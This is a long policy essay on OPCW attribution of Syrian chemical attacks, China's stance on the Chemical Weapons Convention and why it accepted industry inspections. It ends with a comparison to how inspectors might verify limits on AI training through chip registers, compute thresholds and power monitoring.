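The finding connects the gas to a cylinder, the cylinder to a type of aircraft, and the aircraft to a base and a military unit. The case could fail at any of these connections. Chlorine alone would be weak evidence of who was responsible, so the finding depends mostly on the evidence about the helicopter.

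The Team must have "reasonable grounds to believe" its findings, based on information it has corroborated, which is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. The Team cannot convict or punish anyone, and the OPCW's summary of the case names no pilot or commander. But the Secretariat does pass information to a UN body that helps prosecutors build cases over crimes in Syria.

The Kafr Zeita finding is consistent with others. UN and OPCW investigations repeatedly concluded that government forces had used sarin and chlorine bombs, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. Assad's government and its ally Russia denied it each time.

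### Does the treaty allow it?

China's argument is partly legal and partly political. The legal argument is that the powers members gave the OPCW when they ratified the Convention do not include naming perpetrators. Tan (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador TAN Jian, Head of the Chinese Delegation*, told the Council that the OPCW should "keep to its technical nature". On this view, a majority cannot vote to add a power, because that would change the terms agreed to by the states that voted no.

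The political part of China's objection is about how members make decisions. In November 2025 the Chinese delegation to the OPCW complained that "the easy resort to voting has become the norm", and said that members should avoid forcing votes and threatening sanctions. In a position paper the same month, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for full consultation on major questions and for members to keep their tradition of consensus. China argues that imposing a decision on a large minority divides the organisation and weakens the treaty's authority.

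The reply to China's objection is that the treaty makes its members responsible for compliance and gives them the means to act. In its 2020 request to Syria, the Council cited paragraph 36 of Article VIII as its authority to ask a member to "redress the situation". The Conference based the suspension on paragraph 21(k) of the same article and paragraph 2 of Article XII. The members also followed an orderly procedure. The Council told Syria what it had to do and by when, and it left the penalty to the Conference after Syria missed the deadline.

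This reply is strong on the suspension. The Conference cited specific provisions, and one of the three demands that Syria failed to meet concerned its declaration rather than blame for an attack. Syria would have been in default over that declaration even if the Team had never existed.

China cannot easily argue that identifying culprits, as the Team does, is outside a technical body's role. The treaty asks the OPCW to assign responsibility in some situations, such as after a challenge inspection or when nobody knows which state abandoned a chemical weapon, and China itself pushed for the rules on abandoned weapons.

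China could use the same provisions to support its own position. It could argue that negotiators who expressly required the Secretariat to identify who abandoned a weapon could have just as clearly required it to identify who used one. It could also point out that after a challenge inspection, the inspectors supply facts and the Council, made up of governments, judges whether there was a breach, whereas the Team's reports come from the Secretariat and already contain the conclusion.

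But those conclusions do not bind the members, who decide for themselves whether to act. I think that makes the Team a defensible use of the Conference's authority over compliance, though its legal basis is less clear than the suspension's. A ban on using chemical weapons would also be hard to apply if the OPCW could confirm an attack but could not investigate who was behind it. Governments would then have to rely on accusations from national intelligence agencies, which China has particular reason to distrust after the search of the *Yinhe*.

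The appeal to consensus is weaker as a legal argument. The treaty provides for votes, for example when the Council decides whether to stop a challenge inspection. Members may value the habit of deciding by consensus, but a strict consensus rule would have let Syria block its own suspension.

The appeal is stronger as practical advice. Investigators need access, witnesses and money, and a divided membership makes all three harder to get. The Syria missions depend heavily on a trust fund of €64 million in contributions and pledges. The OPCW lists agreements with 30 governments and the European Union, most of them Western, and China is not among them. A critic could say that the accusers are paying for the investigation, though the donors could answer that China is free to contribute.

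### What inspectors found after Assad

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities began opening sites. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the Secretariat has information about more than 100 others that may have been involved. Its teams began visits in March 2025, and by late February 2026 they had been to more than 20 locations, taken 19 samples and collected over 6,000 documents.

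Cooperation did not always preserve the evidence. In August 2025, former Syrian weapons experts told the Secretariat about a site near Aleppo with undeclared storage containers and 75 undeclared cylinders. Security conditions delayed the inspectors' visit until the end of January 2026. By then, more than a dozen of the large containers had been emptied and the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said the cylinders had left the site on 24 December and had reportedly ended up at a local scrapyard, where inspectors saw fragments that might have come from gas cylinders. Syria opened an investigation. The loss could matter for attribution because the weapon at Kafr Zeita was also a cylinder.

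The OPCW's team found much more on a visit in May 2026. The OPCW announced that the team had found a significant amount of undeclared chemical weapons, related materials and documents, according to CBW Magazine's *Chemical and Biological News* (2026). Britain told the Security Council that the finds included dozens of munitions, among them aerial bombs and rockets. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, said the finds confirmed that the former government had withheld information and tried to mislead the Secretariat.

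In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. This was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014, according to *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. In early November a team identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons. Syria says it has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents.

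These discoveries show that the Secretariat was right to keep questioning Syria's declaration. They do not prove who dropped a cylinder on Kafr Zeita, but they make the old government's denials less believable. Access to witnesses and records should let investigators test earlier findings.

Syria's new government has also welcomed the OPCW's attribution work, which China had opposed partly in the name of sovereignty and fair treatment. In May 2026 Syria's justice minister, Mazhar al-Wais, praised the OPCW for "attributing responsibility to those involved".

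Syria's voting rights were a separate problem. Under the 2021 decision, Syria could regain them only after meeting all three of the Council's demands, and in February 2026 it had met none. But in November 2025 the Conference had already allowed the Council to restore the rights in light of "any progress made", adding that this set no precedent. The Council restored them on 9 July 2026. *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany, 2026) records that 67 states sponsored the July decision and that the Council adopted it by consensus.

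China could fairly call this an example of the dialogue it had recommended, since in July 2025 Tan had encouraged the Secretariat and Syria to resolve the matter through cooperation. But the OPCW had tried that with Assad's government for more than a decade, and the breakthrough came when a different government took power and let the inspectors in.

### Has China changed its position?

China's position on attribution hardly changed in 2025 and 2026. In July 2025 Tan said that the Team and similar mechanisms exceeded the Convention's mandate, and that China opposed "solidifying and expanding" them. In October China told a UN committee that such efforts should stop to avoid "further division and confrontation", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

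China softened its wording slightly in November but returned to its firmer position in March 2026. In November, its delegation said that the new Office of Special Missions and the continuation of attribution were so important that all members should discuss and decide on them. On its own, this could mean that China would accept attribution if everyone agreed to it. In March, Shen said that the attribution functions of both the Team and the new office went beyond the Convention.

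Shen objected to the office's attribution functions, not to the office as a whole. China could therefore still accept the office's other work in Syria, on declarations and on whether attacks took place.

Shen gave his speech seven weeks after the Kafr Zeita report, when Assad had been out of power for over a year, so protecting Assad can no longer explain China's position, if it ever did. China more likely objects to the precedent. Once the OPCW has a permanent office that names perpetrators, a majority could direct it at another country, including Russia or one day China. China's 1980 vote for a UN investigation of alleged Soviet and Vietnamese chemical attacks suggests that the target matters to it. However, that investigation did not involve the OPCW, so supporting it did not contradict China's present reading of the treaty.

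China's own event at the annual conference in November 2026 was about Japan's abandoned weapons, Xinhua reported. There is no public sign that China softened its view of findings of blame. Iran made a similar appeal for "a culture of consensus", according to Mehr News Agency's *Chemical arms are unjustifiable under any circumstances*.

On 25 November, by contrast, 34 countries and the European Union called for the OPCW to identify those responsible for using toxic chemicals in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*. Ukraine had reported more than 14,000 cases since 2022. In one of them, a drone attack on a trench in September 2024, OPCW-approved laboratories had confirmed tear gas in samples from the scene. Russia denies using banned munitions and accuses Ukraine of using them.

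The laboratories found that the gas was there, but they did not identify who released it. The Team does that in Syria, but its mandate covers only Syria. In its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain asked the other members to support identification as the next step, which suggests that it expects to need their approval. China has already said that it wants the chemical weapons questions in Ukraine handled within the Convention, and on China's reading that would rule out a new team to assign blame.

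## Why did Beijing accept inspections of its chemical industry?

China has admitted OPCW inspectors to its factories since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, though it says the organisation has no power to name the users of chemical weapons. It has said little about why it accepted inspections. Gill and Medeiros drew on interviews with officials in Beijing in the late 1990s for *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*. They found that Chinese writings on arms control gave little insight into how the government made its decisions.

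Outsiders therefore have to infer China's motives from what it did. They can check each of the main explanations against when China joined, what it sought in the negotiations that ended in 1992, and how it has behaved since 1997.

| Explanation | When China should have joined | What it should have sought | How it should have behaved since |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gave up little of military value | Any time after ending its own programme | Lower costs, but no right to keep weapons | Few problems over weapons |
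| Staying out would have cost trade | Before the trade ban of April 2000 | Open trade among members | Less cooperation if export controls remained |
| It gained a claim on Japan | By the time the treaty bound Japan | A duty on Japan to pay and clean up | Support for strict checks on Japan |
| It improved its standing after 1989 | Early, and no later than Washington | Changes to the text, but no veto | Publicity for its record, few lonely votes |
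| The rules bound everyone equally | No particular date | The same duties for all | Support for the treaty, hostility to closed groups |
| Managed access limited its exposure | Only once the limits were agreed | Protection for secrets | Resistance to wider access |
| Its arms control officials favoured joining | As their influence grew | More flexible positions over time | Steadily better implementation |

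### A weapon China could do without

One possible explanation is that Beijing could accept inspectors because it hardly needed the chemical weapons the treaty banned. China had first tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, and by the 1990s it relied on nuclear weapons rather than poison gas to deter an attack.

Both the timing and China's bargaining fit this explanation. According to *China, a firm supporter of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Zhu, 2019), an opinion article by a Chinese legal scholar for the state broadcaster CGTN, China declared that it had destroyed all its chemical weapons facilities before it ratified the convention. If so, it gave up no working weapons plants by joining. In the Geneva negotiations, China complained about the burden on its factories and the risk of abusive inspections, but it did not ask to keep any weapons.

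China acted very differently over nuclear weapons. Gill and Medeiros say it kept raising its conditions for joining talks on nuclear cuts. In the early 1980s it said it would consider talks once the United States and the Soviet Union had halved their arsenals. By 1988 it wanted "drastic" or "substantial" reductions first. According to *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019), China was still reluctant about thirty years later to accept limits like those on the United States and Russia, even though its own forces had narrowed the gap with theirs.

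The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is a closer comparison because China did sign it, in 1996. But during the negotiations, China carried out six nuclear tests in 25 months, about double its usual pace. There is no known similar surge in China's chemical weapons work in the years before 1997.

Gill and Medeiros would probably disagree that the chemical treaty required little of China. They count China's ratification as only the second time it had agreed to a verifiable limit on its own weapons in a multilateral treaty. China did give up the option of building a chemical arsenal later, but that is a smaller sacrifice than giving up an arsenal it relied on.

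China had little to lose militarily, which explains why it could agree to the treaty but not why it wanted to. The treaty put a heavy burden on civilian industry, so Beijing needed some positive reason to accept it. In 2008 China declared 1,855 industrial facilities, about a third of the world total, according to NTI.

### Trade

Zhu gives trade as one of two reasons China ratified the treaty. China wanted to promote international commerce and scientific exchange in chemicals, and the treaty gave both a legal basis.

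China joined three years before the ban on Schedule 2 trade with non-members began. That fits the prediction, but a government that cared only about trade could have waited until late 1999, watched how inspections went in other countries, and then joined without losing any sales. The exports at stake were also modest.

China pressed hard for open trade in the negotiations, and the final text gave it a principle to cite. But the trade benefits failed to arrive. The United States sanctioned Chinese companies within a month of the treaty taking effect, and the Australia Group kept its export controls. China complained but let the inspections continue. If it had accepted them in exchange for freer trade, we would expect it to have cooperated less at that point.

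Trade is a better reason for staying in the convention. Almost every country is now a member, so a country that left would lose nearly all its foreign buyers and suppliers of Schedule 2 chemicals.

### The claim on Japan

Zhu's other reason is that the Chinese people suffered from Japanese chemical attacks. The treaty let China make a legal claim based on that history, but only as a member, and China joined in time to do so from the day the treaty took effect.

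This explanation accounts best for how China bargained. China submitted its most detailed proposals on abandoned weapons, and it won most of what it wanted. Its later conduct also fits, since it has repeatedly asked the OPCW to keep checking Japan's work.

Japan had already promised in 1992 to deal with the weapons directly, but that promise depended on how well the two governments got along. Gill and Medeiros record that Japan suspended its grant aid to China in 1995 to protest against a nuclear test, and did not say it would restore the aid until 28 March 1997, four weeks before China ratified the chemical treaty. The two decisions were probably unconnected, since China's legislature had approved ratification the year before, but the dispute showed that relations with Tokyo could worsen quickly. The treaty gave China a claim with deadlines and required Japan to report on its progress to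 other governments.

China's claim against Japan gave Beijing a reason to accept the treaty as a whole, including its industry inspections. But the claim cannot fully explain the decision, because China joined other arms control treaties in the same years that offered it nothing from Japan.

### Standing after 1989

In June 1989 the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing, and Western governments responded with sanctions. Gill and Medeiros argue that it was "no coincidence" that China became more constructive on arms control during its diplomatic campaign to recover. The US Congressional Research Service's *China's Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* lists the chemical treaty among the steps China took, starting in 1991, to "mollify concerns" about its weapons exports. China promised to follow international missile export guidelines in 1991–92,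 joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty in March 1992 and signed the chemical treaty in January 1993.

Rabinovitch, who studied how China responds to foreign fears about its rise, adds that China's leaders care about their image both because a good reputation gives them more freedom in foreign policy and for cultural reasons.

The timing supports only part of this account. The events of 1989 cannot explain why China supported a verified ban on chemical weapons in principle, because it had endorsed international verification of a ban in 1987, two years before Tiananmen. *China's Pragmatic Approach to Nonproliferation Policy in the Post-Cold War Era* describes a general shift from "accusation and suspicion" of arms control in the 1970s and 1980s to "guarded endorsement" in the 1990s, but the shift began earlier on chemical weapons.

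China may have accepted terms it disliked because it worried about isolation. In 1992 it objected to the number of factories open to inspection, but it did not block the text when almost everyone else wanted the treaty. The end of the Cold War is another possible explanation, because at about the same time it removed the Soviet threat and made agreement easier for everyone.

The test ban is the best evidence that concern for its standing could change Chinese policy. After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, to its west, had protested about fallout. When China stopped testing in July, it said in its official statement that it was responding partly to "the appeal of the vast number of non-nuclear-weapon states". Its nuclear scientists had wanted more tests, so concern for its standing outweighed the real military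 benefit of continuing.

If China cared about its standing, it would also not have wanted to stay outside the chemical treaty once the United States joined. The two countries ratified on the same day, but China's legislature had approved ratification in 1996, before anyone knew how the US Senate would vote. The American decision could therefore explain when China ratified, but not why it decided to join.

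China's conduct since 1997 suggests that it wants a reputation as a good treaty member, but is willing to be in a small minority to defend its reading of the treaty. It regularly publicises how many inspections it has received, and in November 2025 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the OPCW one of the world's "most universal and effective" international organisations. But China also voted with the losing side over Syria's suspension and the use of aerosols by police.

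### How much was due to American pressure?

A related explanation is American diplomacy, which Medeiros argues in *Reluctant Restraint* played a significant and lasting part in changing Chinese policy on the spread of weapons. His earlier dissertation, *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (2002), describes how American officials raised the issue repeatedly, offered rewards, threatened sanctions and helped to train Chinese specialists.

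His strongest case is nuclear exports. In 1997 China promised Washington in writing to provide no new nuclear assistance to Iran, and in return the Clinton administration put into effect a civilian nuclear trade agreement that had been dormant since 1985. Nobody has documented a similar exchange for the chemical treaty. The main American pressure over chemicals before 1997 was the pursuit of the *Yinhe*, and that pursuit made Beijing more suspicious of inspections.

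Medeiros also finds that China treated some of its promises as political commitments tied to its relations with the United States. If the chemical treaty were one of these, China should have cooperated less when relations worsened, as it did in other areas. It stopped reporting its arms trade to a UN register in the late 1990s because the United States had listed its own exports to Taiwan there. In 1999 it cut military contacts after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade. But relations have been poor for much of the 2020s, and inspections in China still returned to their usual pace after the pandemic. So American pressure is a weak explanation for China's cooperation with the chemical treaty, even if it worked well on exports.

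### Equal rules and limited access

China has long disliked arms control arrangements that other powers run. According to Medeiros, it supported the creation of the Conference on Disarmament in 1978 because the chair would rotate among all 40 members, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union had dominated the previous body. The Chemical Weapons Convention had the same appeal, because every member, including the United States, had to give up the weapons and admit inspectors.

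China committed to less on missiles, where the rules were not equal. The Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal group of exporters that China did not help to create. China promised to follow the group's original guidelines but never accepted the annex listing the controlled parts and technologies. Gill and Medeiros found that Chinese companies used this gap to keep selling missile technology to Iran. By contrast, China wrote the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals into its own law.

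But equality seems to matter to China mainly when it would otherwise be at a disadvantage. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons, and China joined as one of the five. In the chemical weapons talks, China asked for unequal treatment, with the superpowers disarming first.

Governments also tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the talks failed. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says it regretted the failure, which fits the idea that China accepts inspections that apply to everyone. However, this is weak evidence, because China could express regret without having to accept any inspections.

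China would not have accepted even equal rules if they had exposed its military. Sha Zukang, who represented China at the Conference on Disarmament and later headed the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, explained why in 1996, the year the legislature approved the treaty. He said it was "impossible to have absolute military transparency" and opposed demands for openness that ignored a country's "real condition". According to Gill and Medeiros, the military reasoned that a weaker army can deter a stronger one partly by keeping it uncertain, and that openness would reveal China's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

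Managed access addressed much of this concern. China had asked for protection of industrial secrets since 1987, and it accepted the treaty only after negotiators had dropped "anytime, anywhere" inspections, as we would expect if the explanation is right.

Since then, no government has requested a challenge inspection in China, so China has hardly had to rely on these protections to keep its military secrets. Nobody knows how it would react if inspectors asked to enter a missile base.

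### The officials who favoured arms control

Other scholars look at the people who made Chinese policy. Johnston, in *Social States*, asks why governments sometimes cooperate when it does not increase their material power. He studied Chinese diplomats in several security bodies between 1980 and 2000, including the Conference on Disarmament, where they negotiated the chemical treaty. He identifies three ways in which taking part can change behaviour:

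- **Mimicking**: newcomers copy what others in the group do.
- **Social influence**: they cooperate to win approval or avoid disapproval.
- **Persuasion**: they come to believe in the group's aims.

Kent (2007) argues more broadly in *Beyond Compliance* that long engagement with international organisations gradually socialises a state, and that China has increasingly complied with the rules of leading institutions since it entered the United Nations in 1971.

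The number of Chinese arms control specialists grew. Medeiros traces the start to 1982, when the Foreign Ministry set up a disarmament division with five officials. The next year it appointed a special ambassador for disarmament, Qian Jiadong, who knew nothing about arms control but had the trust of senior leaders. The military built its own expertise. In 1991 the General Staff formed the "703 Small Group" to coordinate its policy on subjects including chemical and biological weapons. A separate committee in the defence industry handled questions about the chemical treaty.

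The test ban shows how such officials could affect a decision. Military and nuclear experts said China was not technically ready to stop testing. The Foreign Ministry replied that China's image as a responsible great power was at stake, and that signing would help create peaceful conditions for economic growth. Sha was especially active in putting the ministry's case to military leaders. The top leadership sided with the ministry.

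Something similar may have happened over the chemical treaty, but no comparable account of that debate is available. It is also doubtful because the Foreign Ministry did not have a full arms control department until the autumn of 1997, months after China ratified. The new department had about 40 officials, roughly ten of them in a division for chemical and biological weapons. Medeiros himself says the growth came mainly from China's participation in negotiations, which created a need for experts, so these officials were partly a result of China's decision to take part.

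They are more useful for explaining why Chinese implementation has since become more thorough, with a catalogue of 9,000 chemicals, online declarations and rehearsed inspections. This is what Kent's argument would predict. Frieman, in *China, Arms Control and Non-Proliferation*, judged China's record up to 2001 acceptable by international standards, though it did not always meet American expectations.

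But China's views have not moved in the same direction. Its declaration on inspections was firmer in 1997 than in 1993, and China still opposes giving the OPCW new powers to assign blame. In a review of Johnston's book, Foot highlights his point that states can follow a group's norms without changing their beliefs. That describes China's record better than full persuasion does. Gill and Medeiros saw the same in the test ban debate, where the winning arguments were about China's national interests, not the value of cooperative security.

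### Did China have nothing to hide, or could it hide it?

One objection to all these explanations is that China's consent may mean very little. China may have agreed to inspections because it had no chemical weapons and so had nothing to lose, or because it had some and knew that inspectors would not find them.

The explanation that China had nothing to hide is largely right about the weapons. In 2011, after years of questions, the United States accepted China's account of its past chemical weapons production. By comparison, China resisted nuclear limits, where it had more to lose.

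But China did have something to hide when it joined, because the treaty required it to declare a past chemical weapons programme that it had not admitted. It also accepted repeated visits to a military institute and, in principle, challenge inspections of sites where it keeps secrets unrelated to chemicals. To keep the risk to those secrets small, it relied on managed access and on other governments' reluctance to request challenge inspections.

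The second version is harder to test. Routine inspections could easily miss a small hidden laboratory, and they barely address current American concerns about drugs and toxins or the old question of transfers abroad.

China's proposals for changing the inspections are some evidence that it was not using the system's weak points to cheat, since a government doing so would try to keep them. In a 2023 paper, China asked for fewer visits to flame-retardant plants, which could fit a plan to cheat. But in the same paper, China also supported better sampling at Schedule 2 sites, the category that includes those plants, and repeat visits to plants that inspectors had not seen for many years. Both changes would make cheating harder. China's proposals are easier to explain as an attempt to reduce or share the burden of inspections.

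The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the objection. China accepted inspections in a field where they threatened few of its important secrets, and where the rules let it protect the rest. There is no good public evidence that it joined the convention to hide a stockpile, although inspections cannot rule out secret research.

China signed the test ban despite objections from its own military, which suggests that low stakes were not always necessary for its agreement. But Gill and Medeiros note that China's nuclear programme may have been further advanced than outsiders believed, which would have made giving up tests a smaller sacrifice than it looked. The treaty has also never taken effect, so China has not had to admit any inspectors under it.

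### Why China joined and why it stays

The table ranks the explanations by how well the evidence supports them as reasons for joining. The right-hand column rates them separately as reasons for continuing to cooperate, because a government's reasons for staying in a treaty can differ from its reasons for joining.

| Rank | Explanation | Support as a reason for joining | Support as a reason for staying |
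|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little military value given up | Strong, but a condition more than a motive | Strong, again as a condition |
| 2 | Standing after 1989 | Strong for accepting the final terms | Moderate |
| 3 | Claim on Japan | Moderate to strong | Strong |
| 4 | Managed access | Moderate, as a condition | Strong, though untested at secret sites |
| 5 | Equal rules | Moderate, as a condition | Moderate |
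| 6 | Trade | Modest | Moderate |
| 7 | Arms control officials | Weak, because the internal debate is unknown | Moderate |
| 8 | American pressure | Weak | Weak |

The most debatable part of this ranking is placing standing second and the claim on Japan third. The claim on Japan explains the details of China's bargaining much better. Standing ranks higher because it also explains the nuclear treaties that China joined or signed in the same period. Someone who looked only at the chemical negotiations could reasonably reverse the two. Records of what the military's 703 Small Group advised, or of what the leadership discussed before the 1996 vote, could also change the ranking.

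Neither motive would probably have been enough if the convention had required a large military sacrifice. China wanted a better reputation throughout the 1990s, but it still refused to negotiate cuts to its nuclear arsenal. Joining the chemical weapons convention gave it standing and a claim on Japan, while the burden fell mostly on civilian factories.

Staying in the treaty is also a choice, because a member can withdraw on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The reasons for staying have become stronger in some ways. The annual limit on inspections has kept the burden small even though China's chemical industry has grown. Officials in Beijing and the provinces now have jobs, permits and procedures built around the treaty. China has also invested in the OPCW. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs says China has helped run eight courses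 on protection against chemicals and two for inspectors.

Membership also gives China a place to argue. In November 2025, China Daily (2025) quoted Wang Daxue, the head of China's delegation, complaining of "politicization and division" at the OPCW. If China left, it would lose its vote on decisions it dislikes and its say over Japan's next deadline.

Some of these reasons could weaken. Once Japan finishes destroying its weapons, China will have one less reason to value the inspectors. If members tried to extend the OPCW's power to assign blame so that it covered other countries, the organization could also look more threatening to Beijing. Routine inspections would remain a small burden in either case. That would change only if members raised the annual limit or inspectors began to demand access to places that China considers secret.

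## What would inspectors have to check in AI, and how does that differ from a chemical plant?

AI inspectors would have to start with some of a company's most valuable secrets, whereas OPCW inspectors in China have had little need to see anything the government considers secret. There is no agreement on AI inspection yet. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed only to keep talking and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. But researchers have described in some detail what inspectors would check, and in 2026 they began testing some of those checks.

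Most proposals focus on training. To train a large model, a developer uses thousands of specialised chips in a data centre to adjust the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. This can take months. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference. The same chips can do both, so inspectors who see a hall full of AI chips learn little about whether the operator is breaking a limit on training.

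Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split the problem into declared and undeclared uses of chips. Inspectors would check that declared work is what the operator claims and follows the rules. They would also look for undeclared work, either in a known data centre or in a hidden one. The paper proposes six layers of checks:

- security features built into the chips
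- devices that intercept data travelling between chips
- sensors such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each layer should be able to expose a violation by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the technical layers until research on them has advanced much further.

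### Counting the chips

The equivalent of a chemical declaration would be a register of AI chips and their locations. New chips should be easier to track than chemicals because so few companies can make them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of eight proposals, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. Only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The OPCW, by contrast, has to deal with thousands of chemical sites.

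Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, but about a million might remain unaccounted for.

Inspectors could compare the register with what is in the building. For chip exports, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests live video tours in which an auditor tells the staff where to point the camera. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests physical visits only to the largest clusters. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. Chemical inspectors already use a similar method when a company asks for random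 selective access.

The number of large sites is manageable. A 2023 estimate, probably an undercount, put the number of data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325. Ten megawatts is enough to power about 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip researchers use as a yardstick. At the OPCW's pace of 200 industry visits a year, inspectors could see all of these sites in two to seven years.

Occasional visits are a poor check on training. If inspectors came once a year on a random day, they would have only a 27% chance of arriving during a 100-day training run. Inspectors who arrive late at a chemical plant may still find residue in the pipes, but a chip's working memory empties when the power goes off. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari drew on a database of 33 arms control treaties and recommended continuous monitoring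 as the main check on AI. Under their proposal, inspectors would also visit the most important sites routinely and others when something looked wrong.

### A threshold that shrinks

An agreement also has to specify how much computing brings a training run under its rules. Most proposals set a limit on the total number of arithmetic operations in the run. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. However, Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the Act relies on figures developers report themselves.

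Suppose an agreement set its limit at 10^26 operations, and each chip delivered 4×10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed. A training run at that limit would take one chip 10^26 ÷ (4×10^14), or 2.5×10^11, seconds. Finishing it in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would take about 29,000 chips.

Suppose that each year, better algorithms and data cut the number of operations needed to reach the same capability to a third of the previous year's. The table keeps the chips and the 100 days the same.

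| Years later | Operations needed for the same capability | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0×10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3×10^25 | 9,600 |
| 2 | 1.1×10^25 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 3.7×10^24 | 1,100 |
| 4 | 1.2×10^24 | 360 |

After two years, a developer could build the same model with about a ninth of the permitted operations. The data centre would also be much harder to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably spot a site with about 10,000 H100s, because its cooling towers look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In the example, the data centre falls below 10,000 chips within a year. That threshold comes from a single public analysis, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but the analysis also assumes that nobody is trying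 to hide the site.

The million or so chips that might remain unaccounted for could supply more than 30 runs of the original size at once, if they were as fast as those in the example. Their owners would still need to bring 29,000 of them together unnoticed, though after four years they would need only 360.

Negotiators could set a much lower limit from the start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) together outside a monitored site. The draft was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than people.

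At the speed used above, 16 chips would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so nobody could easily complete a banned run on them today. A run of 10^22 operations would take only 18 days, so a developer could complete one without the required approval. If training efficiency tripled every year, after two years the same 16 chips could train a model as capable as one from a 10^24 run today in about 200 days. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research into better training methods. The Chemical Weapons Convention never had to restrict ordinary industrial chemistry to keep its thresholds useful.

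Tonnage thresholds don't become outdated in this way. Fixed ratios of atoms determine how much nerve agent a tonne of an ingredient can yield, so a one-tonne limit means much the same as it did in 1997. If someone develops a new poison, members can add it to the schedules without lowering the thresholds for other chemicals.

### Watching what the chips do

The most thoroughly tested way to monitor chips is to measure their electricity use. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before.

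Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference. The best disguise adjusted only a small part of the model, in short bursts between stretches of inference. The software detected this 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. When they added a check for the brief dip in power as the chip updates the weights, the rate rose to at least 98%. The disguises they tested also slowed training by 28–69%.

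*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a different approach that works more like a chemical inspection. Kimpson recorded the power use of declared work on one H200 GPU and had software flag anything that looked different. The software caught all 188 bursts of hidden training inserted between stretches of inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

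The weakness is that an operator could secretly train a model while inspectors make the original recording. Kimpson mixed 90 seconds of training into the less than half an hour of declared work that the software used to set its alarm level. The software then missed one form of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. The model was also tiny by current standards, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector.

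A meter on a whole data centre would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. During training, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested on simulated data whether this rhythm can reveal training. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

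The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing to get the same result. The figures are promising, but nobody has confirmed them with measurements from a real data centre. The method would also flag other work with a similar rhythm.

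### Records and samples

Inspectors also need evidence they can check later, like the logs and samples that chemical inspectors use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would sit on every data cable into or out of a data centre. It would compute a hash of all the traffic, a short code that works like a fingerprint. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data.

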